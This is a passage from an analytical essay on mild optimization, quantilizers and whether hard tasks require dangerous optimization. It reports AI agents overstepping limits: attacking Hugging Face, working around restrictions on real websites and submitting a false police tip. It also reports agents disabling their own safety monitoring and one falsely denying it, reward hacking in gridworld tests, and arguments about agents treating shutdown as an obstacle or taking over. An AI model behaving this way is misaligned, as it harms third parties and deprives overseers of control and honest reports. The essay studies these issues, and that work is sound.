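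This proposal changes the agent's objective but not its decision rule, so the agent still maximizes expected utility. It is therefore compatible with the stability theorem that poses a problem for quantilizers. In a reply to readers of Forethought's newsletter, one of the essay's authors made a similar comparison and added that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

Risk aversion discourages large gambles, but it can encourage an agent to check endlessly that it has finished a task. One reader of the newsletter thought that diminishing returns would instead stop an AI from using up the world's resources on such checks. But suppose an agent with α = 0.01 has $10,000 and faces a one in 10,000 chance of losing it all. Removing that risk raises its expected utility by about 0.0001, while giving up $9,000 lowers it by only about 0.00005. The agent would therefore pay $9,000 for protection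 that a risk-neutral agent would value at $1.

Another objection is that an AI that rebels only when it is nearly certain to win gives no early warning. The authors reply that people could pay an AI to reveal that its goals are wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *risk averse ais* thought that people would take a failed takeover attempt much more seriously than complex evidence from a laboratory. The commenter still considered the proposal "probably good if we could do it", but discounted its value heavily.

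Researchers have begun to test whether they can train models to be risk-averse. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character. They put a description in the prompt of a frozen copy of a model, then trained a second copy to respond as the first would, without the description. They trained it on 960 open-ended situations, such as decisions about personal finance or research budgets, and reserved menus of gambles with stated probabilities for testing.

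The researchers tried this on two Qwen and two Gemma models. On the menus, the Gemma models learned the attitude almost as well as copies that still had the description in their prompts, while the Qwen models learned much less. But when the format changed, for example by replacing numbers with words such as "likely", the best Qwen models chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for those trained directly on menus. With Gemma, the directly trained models did as well or better.

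The risk aversion transferred less well to decisions about another person's money or about saving lives. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test the exact degree of risk aversion. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. In the menu tests, models only state which option they would choose in a story about a bank account, so the tests don't show whether an agent with a real opportunity to seize resources would refuse it.

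### Looking for excess optimization in behavior

An agent may go too far because of excess optimization, a misread instruction or poor judgment, and each calls for a different remedy. Excess optimization should raise the agent's score and get worse as selection gets stronger. A misread instruction should cause less trouble once it is rewritten clearly. Poor judgment may not benefit the agent at all.

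In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) reran the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, with four language models. Each of the main tests has a visible reward and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. The prompts described neither the goal nor the reward.

In a test called Boat Race, an agent is meant to complete laps of a track but earns points for stepping onto arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off a single tile. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking, but it earned only 9.4 points, while a Qwen model that completed laps earned 24.1. Because the loop did poorly even on the proxy, it looks more like poor judgment than excess optimization. When a weaker Qwen model was told to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, which suggests that missing instructions explain part of its failure, but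 the best model scored 48.4 without that instruction.

In another test, a short route passes through a hazard and a supervisor is sometimes absent. The models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, so they weren't simply exploiting the absence. Good scores can also mislead, as with one model that seemed safe because it didn't resist being switched off, when it was actually treating the tile that interrupts it as an object to collect.

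The clearest evidence of over-optimization comes from the same paper's training experiments on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised the visible reward, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. Çağatan and Zhao think the models settled on a rewarding strategy before exploring enough to find a safe one. This complicates Shah and colleagues' suggestion that less exploration in training can keep a model from discovering exploits, because too little exploration apparently left these models stuck in one.

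In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models respect goals that have an upper limit. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each played ten runs of 100 steps per task. In one task, a model had to keep two quantities near 100 by adding to them, and lost points whenever either moved too far from its target. Both models mostly succeeded with a single quantity, but with two they often did well at first and then pushed one far past its target.

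In one run, GPT-4o mini kept adding larger amounts until the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target. Near the end it added 325 units, which earned 325 points but brought a penalty of about 110,000. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that such failures resemble runaway optimizers, but an agent maximizing its reward would have stopped. The additions grew in steps of five (310, 315, 320, 325), which fits another explanation they offer, that the model was continuing its own recent pattern. Limiting how hard the model searches would probably not have helped, but a cap on each addition would have reduced the damage. Both models tested were small and are now old, and the paper gives no overall failure rates.

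### The incidents of 2026

More serious cases have since involved agents with access to real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the agents' behavior in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

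This is the strongest case for excess optimization, because the agents went far outside their task to find out about their score. There were also so many agents that limiting the effort of each one might still have left the group able to carry out the attack. Misreading the task may also have contributed, since a cybersecurity evaluation invites agents to attack something. But that would not easily explain why so many agents coordinated when they were meant to work alone.

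On October 20, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. The company said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, ABC News, October 2026). One of the agents afterward falsely denied what it had done, which a misreading of its instructions doesn't explain.

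Anthropic reported its own cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should avoid this kind of persistence, but it had not reliably learned to do so. The behavior is also consistent with excess optimization, provided that getting past the restriction helped Claude complete its task.

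One of the cases seems better explained by poor judgment than by strong optimization. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Sending a false tip doesn't require a powerful search for clever plans, and a less persistent agent might have done the same.

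The companies published these cases because something went wrong, so they don't show how often agents stop when they should. To help identify the causes, developers could rerun each case in a sealed copy of its environment. They could state the restriction more clearly in some runs, as Çağatan and Zhao did with the goal of Boat Race, and change the number of agents or the reasoning budget in others. If clearer wording ended the behavior, misreading would be the likely cause. If the behavior became more common with more agents or more reasoning, that would suggest excess optimization. In the meantime, Anthropic limited its agents' reach by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

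## Do hard and valuable tasks require dangerous amounts of optimization?

Cutting agents off from the internet prevents some accidents, but it also rules out any job that needs the internet. Similarly, a limit on optimization strict enough to make an agent safe may leave it unable to do the work people built it for. The example of painting a car pink obscures this problem because almost any sensible plan would work. But thousands of researchers have worked for decades on curing cancer, and they still don't know which plan would succeed.

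### How rare are the plans that work?

A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution it draws from. Suppose only one plan in a billion succeeds, and the proxy ranks the successful plans first. With *q* = 0.01, the agent picks a successful plan with probability 10⁻⁹/10⁻² = 10⁻⁷, so it will almost certainly fail. To succeed reliably, it needs a *q* of about 10⁻⁹, which raises the bound on its expected hidden cost to a billion times that of the trusted distribution.

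In the table below, *q* equals the share of plans that succeed. The third column shows how rare catastrophic plans must be in the trusted distribution for the bound to guarantee at most a 1% chance of catastrophe. The last column shows how many plans testers would have to draw, without finding a catastrophic one, to be 95% confident that catastrophic plans are that rare.

| Plans that succeed | Bound on hidden cost | Catastrophic plans must be rarer than | Harmless draws needed |
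|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 times the base level | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million times | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion times | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion |

Accepting more risk makes little difference. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that he would accept a powerful AI that carried out some decisive engineering task even if it had just under a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Raising the permitted risk from 1% to 50% relaxes the requirement in the third column by a factor of 50, but in the last row, catastrophic plans would still have to be rarer than one in two billion.

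But these figures describe the worst case. When *q* equals the share of plans that succeed, the agent is picking at random among successful plans, so the risk is the share of *those* plans that are catastrophic. If harm is unrelated to success and one plan in a million is catastrophic, the risk stays at one in a million however small *q* is. A low success rate among plans is therefore dangerous only when the things that make a plan succeed also tend to make it harmful, for example if the fastest routes to a cure mostly involve experimenting on people without their consent.

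Rarity also makes it harder to recognize success. Suppose one plan in a billion works, but one in 100 million only appears to work. Ten of every eleven plans that pass the check are then fakes. If *p* is the share of plans that work and *f* the share that merely pass, the share of passing plans that really work is:

*p* / (*p* + *f*)

If one plan in a billion is good (*p* = 10⁻⁹) and a check wrongly passes one bad plan in a trillion (*f* = 10⁻¹²), about 99.9% of the plans that pass are good. The rarer good plans are, the more accurate the check has to be. This applies to any search that relies on a check, not only to a quantilizer.

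### Why the valuable tasks may be the dangerous ones

Yudkowsky thinks that a pivotal act, an action large enough to prevent a later catastrophe, is necessary and is among the hardest kind of task. In 2021, he expected the first developers of world-threatening AI to have between three months and two years before too many others could build it too. He argued that they would have to use their own system to stop that, because if people could do it without such a system, they could do it already.

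Yudkowsky's usual illustration of a pivotal act is an AI that builds self-replicating nanomachines to melt every GPU, the type of chip that trains most AI systems. He doesn't propose doing this and uses the example only to show how much power such an act might take. A quantilizer would be very poorly suited to the task. No person has ever built such machines, so a distribution of human plans would contain practically no successful ones. The design would have to direct the placement of trillions of atoms, and no person could check all the instructions. The machines would also have to operate in the open, where mistakes could spread.

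In September 2021, Yudkowsky debated this with the researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo suggested that AIs might become far better than people at alignment research before they became good at seizing power, because research depends less on large ambitions and long-term persistence. Yudkowsky replied that the underlying skills overlap too much, just as a system that is very good at driving red cars is very close to being able to drive blue ones, whether or not anyone trained it to.

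Another suggestion was to have an AI state its plans and let people carry them out. Yudkowsky objected that a plan powerful enough to matter would still be dangerous if the people following it didn't understand it. A weaker AI would be safer, but its plans might achieve only what people could achieve alone.

Soares made a related argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Long projects run into surprises, and an agent can complete one only if it returns to the same target after each obstacle. Soares says that such an agent "wants" the target in a behaviorist sense, which implies nothing about feelings. People wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares worries that an agent with this skill would treat an attempt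 to switch it off as another obstacle.

Writing the whole plan in advance would not avoid this. Suppose a research project involves 30 experiments, each with three possible results. A complete plan would need a branch for each of the roughly 200 trillion possible sequences of results. An agent that waits for each result has to think about only 30 results. As Soares pointed out in a comment quoted in the discussion of the essay, a plan for such a project would therefore have to include a system that reasons as the work proceeds, and designers would have to make that system safe.

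Barnett and Gillen (2024) make the case most fully in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*. They call a task hard only if it has an enormous number of possible action sequences, very few of which succeed, if people can specify it only by its outcome, and if it brings up new and varied obstacles. Their examples include curing cancer, the Manhattan Project and proving Fermat's Last Theorem. They accept that AIs can safely do useful but easier work, such as writing fairly simple code, but they don't expect those AIs to speed up research dramatically.

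Barnett and Gillen call a goal consequentialist if, once you know the final state of the world, learning what the agent did along the way tells you almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. An agent can achieve such a goal by ordinary or extreme means, so designers must add a separate constraint to rule out the extreme ones. Barnett and Gillen expect simple constraints to fail under optimization pressure. For example, an agent that may not say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which facts to reveal.

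Barnett and Gillen's argument shows that hard tasks require some goal-directed behavior, but not how much a given task requires. They don't claim that an AI has to be a perfect maximizer to do these tasks, or that it would use any means necessary, so their argument is compatible in principle with mild optimization.

### Can people divide the work into safe pieces?

Christiano replied to Soares that finding good actions is different from wanting their results. A system might be good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" and equally good at answering the same question about Y. People could then use its skill for different goals without the system having a goal of its own.

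Another commenter described how this could work on a six-month project. A person would review each hour of the AI's work and rate how useful its actions seem for the final objective. As in MONA, the AI would learn to take steps that look good to the reviewer, and training would never reward it directly for the final result. The commenter acknowledged that this method might perform much worse than training on final results, but thought that nobody had shown this.

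Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) applies a similar idea to AI development as a whole. It argues that very advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources, instead of one agent with its own long-term aims.

Dividing a task into steps can greatly reduce how much search it requires. Suppose a project has nine steps and an ordinary attempt at each step succeeds one time in ten. A complete plan drawn at random works one time in a billion. But if people can tell after each step whether it worked, they need about ten attempts per step, or 90 in all. A quantilizer could use *q* = 0.1 at every step.

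This also limits the harm if the hidden harms of the steps add up, because the total is then at most ten times the base level. But harm can also come from a combination of steps that each look harmless, as with the factory's 20 safeguards, and the agent could make a harmful combination of nine such steps a billion times as likely. Dividing the work is therefore safest when reviewers can recognize both success and harm one step at a time.

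Barnett and Gillen doubt that research divides up this way. They imagine an assistant that does four hours of human work almost instantly and then reports to a researcher, who works 12 hours a day. To speed up research 30 times, the researcher and assistant together must produce 360 hours of work a day, which is 90 four-hour pieces. The researcher therefore has eight minutes to understand each piece and assign the next.

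They also point to a problem with memory. If the developers erase the assistant's memory after each piece, it will spend the next four hours catching up. If they don't, it can build up skills and pursue plans across many pieces, so it is no longer a four-hour assistant. Some work is also hard to judge before it is finished. If a proof would take a person 12 hours to find, the researcher may be unable to tell after four hours whether the assistant is making progress.

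The eight-minute figure assumes a target of a 30-fold speed-up. With a threefold speed-up, the researcher would have 80 minutes to review each piece, which is much more reasonable. The speed-up can't exceed the ratio of the time a piece of work takes to the time people need to check it. Bounded work is therefore a good answer for anyone who can accept moderate gains or find a much faster way to check, but a weak one for anyone who thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that time will be short.

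### Do instruction-following systems tolerate more error?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions how precise an AI's motivations have to be. Carlsmith grants that if an AI optimizes the long-term future extremely hard for slightly wrong values, the result may be nearly worthless to people. But this is an argument against building a "sovereign", an AI that would shape the future without correction. Carlsmith would rather build AIs that follow instructions and turn down chances to seize power, and thinks they can do this with less exact values.

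The difference resembles that between recognizing a cat and producing the most catlike image possible. An image classifier can have a somewhat strange concept of a cat and still label nearly every ordinary photograph correctly. Searching for the image that best fits the same concept might produce something that no person would call a cat. Carlsmith compares rules against misconduct to classifiers. An honest person checks that an action is honest enough and then chooses on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action available.

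This is close to mild optimization, because it keeps the agent from directly optimizing a concept that its designers may have gotten slightly wrong. But the agent still puts indirect pressure on that concept whenever it searches hard for something else. Suppose one plan in 100 is harmful, and a filter misses one harmful plan in 1,000. A randomly chosen plan that passes the filter is harmful about once in 100,000 times. An agent that searches a million plans will find about ten harmful ones that pass, and will choose one of them if it scores highest.

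Carlsmith acknowledges that people will want some AIs to pursue results over years, and that such an AI may find a harmful route that its rules happen not to cover. Part of Carlsmith's answer is to limit what the AI can do, so that it doesn't have thousands of ways to seize power. Another part is to use AIs of intermediate ability to help make later ones safe. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to depend on AIs that are smarter than people and have strange motivations.

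A later review of Soares's essay adds that an AI could want to finish a long task and also want to act with integrity, as many people do. If its desire to act with integrity is strong enough, the AI will follow it when the two conflict. A very capable agent could then do long projects safely, but developers would have to work out how to give an AI the right motives instead of how to limit its optimization.

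### Hard for people, or hard on the world?

A task can be extremely difficult without requiring an agent to change the world much. One example is finding a particular 100-digit factor of an enormous number. A random 100-digit guess has roughly one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of being right, so on Yudkowsky's measure, finding the factor takes about 330 bits of optimization, far more than opening a safe with a six-digit code. But the result is only a number, and anyone with a computer can check it by division.

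The history of AI is another reason not to judge a task's danger by how hard people find it. Ngo begins *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021) by observing that AIs solved several grand challenges, such as chess, while being much less general than people had expected. A chess program searches a huge number of positions and beats every human player, but it can affect only the game.

Yudkowsky accepted part of this point in the 2021 discussion. A system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by combining a vast memory of shallow patterns with a deep search. Yudkowsky said that if a machine-checkable proof could save the world, this would become the obvious line of research, but nobody could name such a theorem. Scientific research seemed harder to make safe because people have to judge the results, and the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments that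 change it.

### What the proofs of 2026 show

AI systems have since done very hard mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof had 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) reports that several independent checks confirmed it within a day.

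In September, OpenAI published a similar result about fluid flow, a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. In November, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge proved, with a great deal of help from AI, that blowup can happen without an outside force. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026) describes this proof and a related one for the Euler equations, both of which have computer-checkable versions.

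This was not mild optimization in the sense of limited effort. The 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent, so a tight cap on total computation would probably have prevented the result. A quantilizer over human attempts would also have been useless for the Riemann hypothesis, since mathematicians had tried for 167 years without success. Any *q* small enough for the quantilizer to find a proof would have made the bound on hidden cost meaningless.

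The search could be that hard because the check was so reliable. In the earlier formula, *p* was tiny, but *f* was far smaller still, because a text that only resembles a proof almost never passes Lean. Independent checks reduce *f* further. Reading all 17 million lines at one line a second, without stopping, would take more than six months, but people only need to confirm that the theorem at the end says what they meant. A computer checks the proof. This avoids the eight-minute problem that Barnett and Gillen described.

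Barnett and Gillen's own list of hard tasks includes proving Fermat's Last Theorem, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems at least as hard. The results therefore count against the broad claim that AIs capable of such work are too dangerous to use for it. Barnett and Gillen could answer that a proof has fewer kinds of obstacles than a cure for cancer, and that people still helped. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

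The results do less to settle the argument between Ngo and Yudkowsky, because both had thought that superhuman theorem-proving might be possible without much danger. Yudkowsky's view gets some support from the fact that Claude is a general-purpose AI that also writes software and operates websites, not a program that can only prove theorems. The same system can therefore do hard searches whose results people can check and tasks whose results they can't, as one would expect if the skills overlap. The proof was safe to use because of how people received and checked it, not because the system that found it was narrow.

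Agents can also do harm while producing a harmless final output. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were supposed to be isolated. If agents have access to real computers while they look for a proof, Lean will check the proof they submit but not what else they did. The search needs its own limits, such as a sealed environment.

A proof checker doesn't help with most valuable work either. Lean can confirm that a theorem about an AI system follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe the real system. No program can confirm that a company's ten-year strategy is wise or that a new drug has no rare side effects. In such cases *f* may be much larger than *p*, and a harder search would then mainly find more convincing failures.

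Some evidence suggests that current systems behave worse on work of this kind. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes problems such as AIs overselling their work, based on the author's own use of them. Much of that use involved very difficult tasks, tasks whose results are hard to check, or agents that ran for a long time without supervision, which the author thinks makes misalignment more common or more visible than in typical use. This is one user's experience, and the tasks were often difficult, long and hard to check at the same time, so we can't tell from it which feature matters most.

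### Which tasks can a mild agent do?

How much people need mild optimization, and how much they lose by using it, depends on how well they can check whether a task succeeded, how widely the output affects the world, and how rare good plans are under a trusted distribution.

| Task | Can people check success? | What does the output affect? | How rare are good plans? | Reasonable approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
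| Paint a car pink | Yes, by looking | One car | Common | A mild agent |
| Prove a famous conjecture | Yes, by computer | A text file, if the search is sealed off | Extremely rare | A hard search in a sealed environment |
| Find a new drug | Partly, through years of trials | Patients | Rare | A hard search for candidates, then testing in stages |
| Run a company for ten years | Profits yes, hidden harms often not | Staff, customers and markets | Common for modest success, rare for extraordinary success | A mild agent with regular human review |
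| Stop everyone else from building dangerous AI | Not before it is too late to correct mistakes | The whole world | Possibly absent from human plans | None that is known to be safe |

Good checks and limited effects on the world can make up for good plans being rare, as they did in mathematics. If good plans are common, a mild agent can succeed even when nobody can check the result very well, because it stays close to what people already do. The dilemma is severe only when good plans are rare, checks are poor and the output has far-reaching effects.

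Designers can sometimes change a task so that it falls into a safer row. For example, an AI could propose molecules for a drug but not run the trials, so its output is only a list that chemists can examine. It could also write software with a proof that it meets a precise specification. Both changes leave some of the work to people, who still have to find out what the molecule does in a patient or write the right specification.

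People disagree about whether anyone will ever have to attempt a task like the one in the last row. Christiano, among others, doubts that a single pivotal act by an aligned AI is the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Many smaller contributions to safety research, security and regulation might be enough. Suppose a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 does 1,000 modest tasks, each with an average hidden harm of 0.01 units under the trusted distribution. If the harms are additive, the expected total is at most 100 units. For a single task with the same average harm under the trusted distribution and a *q* of 10⁻⁹, the expected harm could be as high as 10 million units. The smaller tasks are much safer by this measure, but they can replace the single task only if together they achieve enough, soon enough.
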